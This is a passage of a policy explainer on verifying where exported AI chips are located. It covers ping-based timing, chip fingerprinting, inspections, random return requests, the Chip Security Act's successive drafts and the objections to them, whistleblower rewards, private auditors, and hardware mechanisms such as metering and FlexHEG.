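Here *d* is the distance from the landmark to the chip, *v* is the signal's speed, *t* is the round-trip time and *p* is the time the chip takes to process the challenge. The formula divides by two because the signal covers that distance twice.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, and the processing time is negligible, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away, dividing by 2 because the signal travels both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,500 ÷ 200 = 25 milliseconds. The 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, but it does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore is only about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur.

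If the verifier assumes that signing takes 2 milliseconds and a faster chip does it in 1, the formula will give too small a distance. Setting the processing time, *p*, to zero is safest, though it makes the circle slightly too large. Assuming that signals travel at fibre speed can also make the distance too small, because radio and satellite links are faster. Using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, would widen the circle in the example to 600 km, still far short of Shenzhen.

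A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, but extra delay only makes the chip look farther away. A chip in Shenzhen could appear to be in Kuala Lumpur only by replying sooner than a signal could make the journey. Long delays prove very little, since a chip that hasn't been smuggled may also take 30 milliseconds to reply over a slow connection. The system can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but it cannot prove that one is in China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberately slowed replies would produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations, which could prompt an investigation.

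Several landmarks can locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. A later design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and suggests shrinking the circles through calibration. The landmarks would regularly time messages to one another over known distances to measure how far a message usually travels in, say, 10 milliseconds over real cables, including detours. A distance limit that covers about 95% of those measurements would then set the size of each circle. This makes the estimate more useful but weakens the guarantee, because a message on an unusually fast private line could exceed a limit based on ordinary internet traffic. For the same reason, the document recommends repeating measurements over hours or days before accusing anyone.

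### Tests and costs

The published tests suggest that timing can usually identify the right country if enough landmarks are nearby. The design document cites research that located servers in Europe with a median error below 100 km using 80 landmarks, and similar results in the United States with 450.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to locate rented AI chips by timing replies over the network. For a machine in Sofia, timings from 30 reference points showed only that it was within 3,168 km of one of them, which could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik. They did much better with a B200, which they timed from 169 measuring devices around the world. They discarded one device's physically impossible reading, and the remaining readings placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The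 nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine could be at most 79 km from it.

These results came from machines whose owners were not trying to cheat. The B200 test also timed replies from the computer that held the chip, and the chip itself did not sign them, so the test shows how precise the timing can be but not how secure the whole system would be.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version of the full method has worked on Nvidia's H100, which already has the secret key the method requires. The demonstration used ordinary servers rented from Google, according to Transformer, so a landmark network might not need new buildings or machines. An AI chip usually cannot run the exchange by itself, so the ordinary processor beside it has to relay the messages. A secure version must ensure that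 this processor can deliver signatures but not create them.

Nvidia has built a similar feature into its software for managing data centres. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as looking up an internet address. The feature does little to stop smuggling, because the chip's operator decides whether to install the software and can remove it.

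IAPS estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre business currently takes in $12.5 million about every fifteen minutes. Writing the chip software would cost less than $1 million. The 2024 IAPS paper estimated that a system could be set up and run for several years for less than $1 million. At $25,000 per landmark, that would pay for only about a dozen landmarks over three years, so the estimate can only be for a small network aimed at a few smuggling routes. None of these figures includes the cost to data-centre operators or the cost of staff to follow up suspicious results.

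Estimates of how long the work would take differ more. IAPS thought it might take as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that could start within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method highly feasible but estimates two to four years. The gap may come partly from the systems' different purposes, since a treaty between rival states would need a system that withstands a government's best efforts to cheat, while a system against smuggling is useful if it catches most commercial dealers.

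### Stolen keys and slow connections

The method assumes that nobody can copy a chip's secret key. Someone who extracted the key could use a decoy in Kuala Lumpur to respond in place of the chip while the chip ran in China. Extracting the key would be difficult because it is inside the silicon and removing it takes specialised laboratory equipment. But a state has such equipment, and Nvidia did not design the relevant security features to withstand advanced physical attacks.

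*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, so there is no key to steal. A program makes a chip's many processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. Each request includes a number, called a seed, that changes the race, so old answers are useless. The manufacturer would record each chip's answers to many seeds before selling it.

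Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s with two seeds and ten runs for each. They used eight runs to register a chip and two to test whether they could recognise it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%. Alpay and Alpay also told chips apart perfectly by timing their access to memory, but they compared two different models. Tee and Happel's result is more relevant to smuggling, since a decoy would probably be another chip of the same model. Still, 24 chips are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands a real system would cover, and nobody has shown that the fingerprints stay the same after years of use or in a hotter room.

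A bigger obstacle is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the formula treats as processing time. If that time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance limit would shift by 2,900 km, more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. An owner who found a way to run the program slightly faster could use the time saved to hide a move to China. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and say the method needs more testing against people who try to defeat it. For now, fingerprints are more promising as an extra check on a chip's identity than as a replacement for the signed reply.

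Rajaraman and colleagues address a different problem, which is that reply times vary even when a chip is where its owner says it is. A verifier has to accept slow replies or it will keep accusing innocent owners, but every extra millisecond it allows lets a chip about 100 km farther away pass the test. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a private 5G base station at each approved site, so that replies bypass the computer around the chip. They would also use a type of 5G designed for tasks such as remote surgery, where delays must be short and consistent.

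In simulations, the slowest replies that the verifier had to accept took only 2.6 milliseconds longer than the fastest, so a chip up to about 260 km away could go undetected. The system rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away, while ordinary 5G did so only at 2,000 km. The simulations covered only one chip on an otherwise idle base station. The design needs new chips and a base station at every site, so it cannot help find chips Nvidia has already sold.

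### Chips that never answer

A chip that is switched off in a crate or warehouse cannot answer a challenge, even with better keys and faster radios, so nobody can detect a diversion while the chip is in transit. After it arrives in China, its new owner can keep it from contacting the landmarks. The system would then receive no reply, which could also mean a broken chip, a blocked connection or a delayed building project. A missing reply becomes useful evidence only if owners have to register each chip and explain why it has stopped replying.

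The dummy servers in the Super Micro case contained no working chips, so they could not have signed a challenge. But the buyer claimed to be storing its servers, so it could have said they were not yet plugged in. Delay-based verification would have exposed the scheme only if the buyer had faced a deadline for connecting the servers, or if someone had asked why it kept buying so many servers it did not use.

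Timing is also less useful near borders. Taiwan is less than 200 km from mainland China at the closest point, so an error of 100 km might be too large. The design document recommends placing landmarks more densely in Taiwan and South Korea. Timing cannot show who is using a chip either, so a chip in Malaysia will pass every location test even if a Chinese company is renting it.

### Inspections, video calls and random returns

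Avellar and Grunewald compared timing with other ways of locating chips. They rated how reliably each would catch three types of offender: commercial buyers using shell companies, professional brokers and well-funded groups linked to a state.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access to the owner's site or data | Existing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established |
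| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Established |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Relatively established |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | New |
| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive | New |

The ratings are the authors' judgements and do not come from tests. Grunewald works for IAPS, which developed the case for delay-based verification, so the method's high rating is not neutral. The rating also seems generous, since the authors define "high" as difficult for all three types of offender to evade, yet acknowledge that determined offenders could evade this method. The rating makes more sense for chips that are switched on and connected than for chips in general.

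Inspectors can examine chips in storage, which timing cannot do, but they are expensive and BIS has few of them. The Super Micro dummies show that the value of a visit depends on what inspectors check. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming the identity of everyone present, looking for signs that someone has moved the serial-number stickers, and testing whether the equipment works. The strongest check would be to switch on a few randomly chosen servers and have their chips sign a challenge, which a dummy could not do. This takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then confirming with signatures.

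Video calls save the cost of travel but are easier to stage than visits in person. In a directed tour, an employee walks through the data centre with a camera while an auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can watch a site continuously, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses them to monitor nuclear material. The main new danger is that AI-generated video might replace the live picture with a convincing fake. Inspectors can also miss undeclared sites. In the 1980s the agency concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

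Random return requests are the simplest idea on the list. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, which would examine it and send it back. A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If an owner has moved a fraction *f* of its chips, the chance that *n* random requests will include at least one of the missing chips is:

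1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Five requests would have a 97% chance of catching an owner who had sent half of its chips to China. If only a tenth were missing, it would take 29 requests to have a 95% chance. Some smugglers could still fetch a chip back before the deadline, but doing so repeatedly would be expensive and risky. Owners could also send a different chip with a forged serial number, so embassy staff would need training and secure storage.

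The burden on honest owners would probably be small. One American research centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s already replaces about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while it examined the original. The method works for chips in storage and needs no new software, so it covers the main gap in delay-based verification. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timing as a constant, cheap check, followed by a video call or visit when something looks wrong.

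Most of these methods need an accurate list of which chips should be where, and BIS does not have one. Its licence applications and export filings record what companies have shipped, not what each site holds now. Even without such a list, an inspector can sometimes notice that a site is too small for everything its owner has bought. In the Super Micro case, according to the indictment, the Southeast Asian buyer could not store or use all the servers it was ordering.

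## What would the Chip Security Act require, and are the objections to it sound?

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, require a way to check that exported AI chips have not reached China or another forbidden country. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025. A week later, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and seven other House members introduced a companion bill (Reuters 2025). The Act's sponsors have since rewritten it several times, and supporters and opponents often argue about wording it no longer contains.

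### What the bill would require

In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers AI chips and servers that are already under export controls and are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches. The requirement applies when a chip leaves the United States or changes hands abroad, so it doesn't cover chips inside the United States or chips already abroad that stay with the same owner.

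The amendment lists four acceptable kinds of check:

- periodic audits or counts of the chips at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, provided that an American company keeps secure control of the chips;
- "ping-based" verification, in which a trusted server times a chip's signed reply;
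- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Commerce Department would choose among these methods and could set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, it might require pings in Malaysia and accept an attestation in Britain. It could also rely on audits and attestations everywhere, so the bill does not guarantee the use of pings.

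If the president signed the measure on 31 December 2026, Commerce would face these deadlines:

1. By late July 2027 it must assess the possible methods and their costs, consult industry and outside experts, and tell Congress which methods it plans to require.
2. By late September 2027 it must propose regulations.
3. By the end of December 2027 it must issue a final rule and start requiring the checks.
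4. By the end of December 2028 it must report on possible improvements, and then do so annually for three more years. After each assessment it has two years in which it may require any improvements it thinks appropriate.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that advanced AI may arrive before some of the bill's deadlines. The last step the bill requires could indeed come after 2030, and Amodei expects the critical period to have arrived by 2030. But Commerce could act before the deadlines.

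The act would also let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Breaking the rules would count as a violation of the main export control law.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. The estimate excludes what the checks would cost exporters, because the office does not count new conditions on export licences as mandates on business.

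### How the bill has changed

The U.S. House and Senate versions of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) are nearly identical, except that the Senate bill gives the Defense Department a role in the studies. Both differ considerably from the June 2026 amendment.

| | Bills of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What chips must have | A mechanism that verifies location | A mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, to the extent that Commerce's own recommendations support it |
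| Reports of diversion | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a check cannot confirm that a chip is not diverted |
| Methods to study | Include checking what a chip is computing, and modifying smuggled chips | Mention neither of these, but allow "any other method" |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it judges appropriate | Commerce may require them |
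| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Nothing in the measure directs Commerce to require them |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive the rules under certain conditions |

A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside an approved area. The clause about them first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up rewrite from July 2025. This draft also doubled the first deadline to a year and dropped the study of ways to modify smuggled chips.

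In August 2025 Huizenga prepared a version of the Act as an amendment to that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). It was unfinished and still contained the drafting note "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from technical help from the administration and feedback from industry. The committee's version already had the one-year deadline and a choice of methods. According to the passage Rehman quotes, it required checks "to the maximum extent practicable".

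The June amendment replaced that phrase with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce sends to Congress. This could weaken the bill considerably, because Commerce would both impose the rule and help decide how demanding it is. The methods it recommends must be cost-effective and preserve American technological leadership, and an administration that disliked tracking could recommend very little.

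Supporters have sometimes described a stronger bill than this. In March 2026 FDD Action said the bill would require location verification before export and reporting of diversion. Under the June amendment, Commerce could decline to require either. The final wording may differ again, because negotiators had not published the defence bill as of 4 December (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

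Audits and attestations also have weaknesses. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment. The amendment lets Commerce require surprise visits but does not oblige it to. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case illustrate the risk of deception. The case is also a reason for caution about attestations, because prosecutors charged a co-founder of an American company, who denies the charges.

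### Is it another Clipper chip?

The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to keep a copy of each. Every encrypted call carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field", which officials with the copy of the chip's key could use to recover the key to the conversation. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and the Clinton administration's support for it collapsed.

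The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued in an article about the May 2025 bill that tracking could repeat this mistake. Someone who broke into the tracking mechanism might use it to locate or disrupt sensitive American chips.

The Clipper chip is a poor comparison for timed replies because it gave officials access to what people were saying. In a ping test, the server only receives a signature and measures a delay, which shows roughly how far away the chip is but nothing about the model or data on it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Action Fund, makes this argument well in *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of seven supposed myths about the bill. The paper adds that data-centre operators already collect readings of each chip's power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model.

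In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could shut the government out of its back door in the Clipper chip. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the access field, so a user could expect to produce a valid fake in about 65,000 attempts and then encrypt calls that officials could not unlock. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the back door. The flaw is a better warning about people evading a government check than about hackers exploiting one, and evasion is a serious problem for chip tracking too.

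Some security risk remains because a program that can use a chip's secret key and communicate with outside servers may contain bugs, and a badly designed one could help an attacker. The June amendment exempts chips in the United States, but Nvidia sells much the same products at home and abroad, so a flaw in shared software could affect chips in both places.

The Action Fund goes too far when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it relies on states that nothing in the bill may be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Congress would therefore not be ordering Commerce to require a kill switch, but the clause would not stop Commerce from requiring one. The amendment never mentions back doors or spyware, though the same clause covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully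 undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The August 2025 draft lacked the word "meaningfully", so the newer wording offers slightly less protection.

The Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, but the bill contains no such limit. Every version since May 2025 would let Commerce verify where exported chips are and keep a record of each one's location and user. The May 2025 bills would let it demand this information only from companies with export licences or other authorisations, while the June amendment would let it demand the information from almost anyone who handles the chips.

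Such a register would help inspectors, who currently have no list of which chips should be where. But foreign spies who stole it would learn where much of the world's AI hardware was. This is a stronger privacy and security objection than the Clipper comparison, and Congress could address it by limiting who may see the register and how long Commerce may keep the data.

### Is the technology ready?

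In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations have argued that the technology must first be validated "at a global deployment scale". They point out that many data centres are "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks, so they could not respond to a ping.

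The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the industry opposes deployment while asking for evidence that only deployment could provide. Air-gapped sites could use audits or attestations instead. The Action Fund also cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and quotes Nvidia's statement that software for verifying location is "technically feasible to develop".

Nvidia's wish to sell to China has complicated its public position. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected back doors in the H20, and referred to American proposals for tracking chips. China had some reason to ask, since the May 2025 bills called for a study of ways to modify chips that foreigners had obtained illegally. Nvidia responded within days with a statement promising "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

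That December Nvidia announced its optional monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling. The company has since reportedly required cloud customers abroad to use it. If so, some of the buyers who matter most can no longer opt out.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that when he privately discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". But "they never put anything in writing", he said, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

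Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is his own recollection of private conversations. It is still plausible, because it is consistent with Nvidia's published statement and with the existence of Fleet Intelligence. But it doesn't show that Nvidia thinks tracking would work against smugglers. An engineer could truthfully say that the company can build the software while doubting that it would withstand a determined attempt to evade it.

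Companies that sell tracking technology have a financial interest in calling it ready. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location verification, argues that location checks could stop smugglers from naming a permitted country and then shipping chips onwards. The six tracking companies that wrote a letter about the bill in June 2026 could also gain customers from a legal requirement. These companies' expertise is relevant, but the H100 prototype is better evidence that the technology is ready than assurances from prospective suppliers.

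The trade associations are right that nobody has tested ping-based tracking on a global scale against owners who are trying to defeat it. Their suggestion that companies might be unable to comply is weaker, because the first requirement is limited to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Inspectors were also visiting data centres long before anyone proposed pinging chips, and Commerce could require another method if pings did not work.

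It is harder to say whether the system would catch smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law calls delay-based methods "often unreliable for pinpointing precise locations". That is true, but it matters little when the aim is to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. The group makes a stronger point when it notes that a server's location does not reveal who controls it, so tracking can't replace checks on customers.

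The Act's effectiveness would depend heavily on what happens when a chip stops replying. Under the May 2025 bills, a licence holder would have had to report only "credible information" of diversion or tampering, and a chip's failure to reply might not have counted. The reporting rule in the June amendment would apply whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was still outside a forbidden country, after a reasonable time for repairs. This rule would be much more useful against an owner who disconnects the chips. But Commerce is allowed to leave it out, and the amendment is stronger than the original bills on this point only if Commerce includes it.

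### Would foreign buyers turn to Chinese chips?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects that tracking would require extra components, power and processing, which would make American chips slower and less attractive. According to the Action Fund, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association have similar worries about competitiveness.

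The claim about performance is weak if Commerce chooses audits or pings. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to chips, and answering an occasional ping takes negligible computing power. The concern would be more serious if Commerce later required new security hardware.

Distrust could hurt American companies more than slower chips would. A government in the Middle East or Southeast Asia may not want the United States to keep a record of the chips in its data centres, even if the chips themselves reveal little. China's complaint about the H20 showed how easily a government can use an American proposal as an argument against American products, even before the proposal becomes law. The amendment requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with strict data laws, but this would not reassure a buyer who objects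 to American oversight itself.

In reply, the Action Fund argues that tracking would increase exports. Without tracking, the United States must either restrict sales to countries where smuggling is common, which pushes those countries towards Chinese suppliers, or accept that some chips will end up in China. If sellers could verify where chips were, officials could safely approve more sales. The argument has become more relevant since November 2026, when Commerce began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries. Some buyers there might prefer location checks to a long wait for a licence.

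But the bill only asks Commerce to recommend ways of relaxing controls for chips with security mechanisms, and does not require it to relax any. The drafts of July and August 2025 suggested faster licensing for chips with improved mechanisms, but the June amendment omits this. Buyers could therefore face tracking on top of the existing restrictions. The argument that the bill would help exports depends on a later decision by the same officials who have recently been adding licence requirements.

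The amendment does include a remedy if sales suffer, though its conditions would make a waiver slow. Commerce must compare American chips with foreign competitors every year, and may waive the rules only if it finds that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that it cannot offset them by using its other export control powers against the foreign chips. It must also give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

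Nobody has measured how many customers would leave because of tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that China cannot yet meet world demand, which suggests that few customers could switch to Chinese chips quickly. Switching will become easier as Chinese chipmakers expand. Nvidia's experience with Fleet Intelligence abroad could provide the first real evidence, although customers may object less to monitoring by a supplier than by a government.

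### Does tracking prepare the way for remote control?

Critics also worry about what might follow the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law noted that researchers at RAND and CNAS had proposed chips that would need renewed permission to keep working at full power, or that would report on how owners used them. It warned that a kill switch could endanger lives if hospitals or other essential services depended on the chips.

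This was a fair reading of the May 2025 bills. They told Commerce to study ways of modifying smuggled chips and of checking what chips were computing, and then to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate. They contained no clause about kill switches, but remote control might have come about under them without another law.

The later changes answer much, but not all, of this objection. Commerce must still study "any other method" that could prevent unauthorised use of chips, and may then require improvements. The clause on kill switches says only that the bill does not direct Commerce to require them. Another clause preserves all of the department's existing powers over exports, which might already be broad enough to make a kill switch a condition of a licence.

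As the Action Fund points out, a chip with ping-based tracking software would keep working normally even after someone had moved it. But once chips regularly prove their identity to an outside server and officials know where each one should be, two of the things a licensing system needs would already exist. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's view that software features "controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A legally required check is not fully under the user's control, so the quotation supports the Action Fund's case less than it seems to.

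Some of the bill's supporters want to go further. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, according to Newsroom America. Under it, advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Safety advocates who hope to enforce limits on AI training have reason to welcome this, while China hawks could use it to make smuggled chips worthless.

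Foster's plan is evidence that the critics are right about what some lawmakers want. It is weaker evidence against the Chip Security Act, because he evidently thinks he needs a separate law to get it. The Act's clause on kill switches says that the bill does not direct Commerce to require them. Congress could separate the bill from Foster's plan much more firmly by changing that clause to say that Commerce may not require them. The Action Fund should have no objection, since it already tells the public that the bill forbids kill switches.

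## What other compute security measures do safety advocates propose?

Tracking chips is useful only if somebody acts on the results. Safety advocates therefore want BIS to have more money and help from informants and private auditors. Many also want chips that let outsiders check or limit how their owners use them. Finally, they want AI companies to guard their trained models, because a thief who copies a model doesn't need the chips that trained it.

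### Money and staff for BIS

BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on how foreign buyers use the goods it controls, and probably very few of these checks involve AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau requested $158 million for defence-related export enforcement, nearly three times the 2024 figure, and $6 million for 19 posts to add specialised engineers. Congress provided $235 million for the whole bureau for 2026, according to bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). This was 23% more than the year before, but less than BIS had requested for its defence-related work alone. A later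 draft bill from the committee would give BIS $414 million for the 2027 fiscal year.

The dispute over Megaspeed suggested that even with larger budgets, enforcement would still depend on how aggressively officials want to pursue violations. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that fines for violations are rising while government training for exporters has slowed, leaving honest companies with less help following rules that change often.

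### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects as a result. Senators Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) and Mark Warner (D-Virginia) introduced it in April 2025. The Senate unanimously passed an amended version in May 2026, and the bill then needed the House's approval (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Analysts at IAPS, CNAS and American Compass had all recommended such a programme.

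BIS would run a secure website for reports and open a formal investigation into any credible one within 60 days. The bill would also protect informants from retaliation by their employers. It is modelled on the whistleblower programme of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. That programme has helped to bring in more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*.

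The largest known violation shows why BIS might need informants. Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, from TSMC. The scheme came to light only when an outside firm took a Huawei chip apart. Lawfare identifies the firm as TechInsights and says TSMC had shipped millions of chips by then. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, so an insider who reported the scheme could have earned up to $300 million. Tips already play some part in enforcement. In March 2025, an anonymous tip led Singapore's authorities to arrest three people over $390 million worth of AI servers.

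BIS can pay a reward only if it collects a fine, which weakens the scheme because many smugglers are small resellers abroad with few assets and no American business to lose. IAPS replies that large server makers and distributors, most of them headquartered in the United States, may also break the rules. The programme would therefore give employees of large companies a much stronger incentive than it would give someone who works for a shell company in Malaysia.

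BIS might also seek unjust fines if it could spend the money as it liked. IAPS wants Congress to restrict the fund to rewards and the costs of running the programme. The Senate's version, as Warner describes it, partly meets this request because any money left over would go to the Treasury.

### Private export auditors

IAPS proposes that buyers of certain goods hire independent firms to check that nobody has diverted the goods. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their inspection plans and penalise those who failed to carry them out. An auditor would visit a data centre, check that the number of servers was right and examine a few at random.

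Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided auditors visited large sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price. That is roughly $3,000 an inspection, which seems low for a foreign trip by a skilled inspector. But even at ten times that price, audits would add only 0.05% to the cost of the chips.

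Small sites are harder to cover. If auditors chose sites strictly in proportion to their chips, the chance of visiting a site with a share *s* of all the chips at least once in six months would be:

1 − (1 − *s*)^420

For a site with 1,000 of the million chips, that is about 34%. Smugglers who spread their purchases among many small buyers would therefore have a good chance of going unnoticed for months.

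The proposal also creates a conflict of interest, because buyers would pay the firms that inspect them, and an auditor that found too many problems might lose customers. BIS's power to withdraw accreditation would help, but only if BIS noticed that an auditor was being lenient. Grunewald thinks 6 to 14 staff could run the programme. The programme has no bill of its own, but BIS could introduce it by making audits a condition of export licences. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would also accept attestations from organisations that Commerce considers reliable, which could include accredited auditors.

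### Checks and limits built into chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or added to a chip that lets others check or limit how someone uses the chip. Location verification is the simplest example. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more ambitious ones. Its ten authors include researchers from RAND, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

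**Attestation** would let a developer prove what software its chips had run. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts. It contains a secret key installed at the factory, starts up only with firmware signed by Nvidia, and can sign a report on its own state. It can also run programs in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. A developer could use these features to show a regulator that a model had taken a particular safety test, without handing over the model. However, researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel's processors. Nvidia's first version also protected only one chip at a time, while developers train leading models on thousands. The company said it would add support for groups of chips.

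**Metering** means counting the operations a chip performs so that an inspector can tell whether its owner has exceeded an agreed limit on training. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the firmware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute has designed a more secure version that would place about 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block would hold a usage allowance that fell with every authorised calculation. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

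**Limits on linking chips** could leave a group of chips able to serve users but almost useless for conventional training with other groups. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging adjustments to its weights. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, a full set of adjustments is about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a group could send out only 1 gigabyte a second, one exchange would take more than 13 minutes, and training involves many thousands of exchanges. The same connection could send users about five million words or word fragments a second, at roughly 200 bytes each.

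Engineers are reducing that difference by developing methods that exchange data less often. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. He found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without disrupting other scientific computing.

**FlexHEG**, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, would combine several of these functions. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through a second, secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could count operations, save copies of the chip's memory and decide which other chips it may connect to. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the processor's secret keys or permanently disable the chip. Parties to an agreement could change the rules later without replacing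 the hardware. But all the security would depend on one component, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

Ansari reviewed the technical literature and rated each idea's readiness. His rating "needs research" means an idea is plausible but has no working prototype at the required level of security.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
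| Attestation of what chips run | Needs research | Attacks by owners with physical access; large clusters |
| Metering inside the chip | Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters |
| Limits on linking, built into chips | Speculative | Training methods that need little communication |
| Limits on linking, through outside equipment | Near-term | The same, plus access to the site |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | Tamper-proof enclosure; effect on speed |

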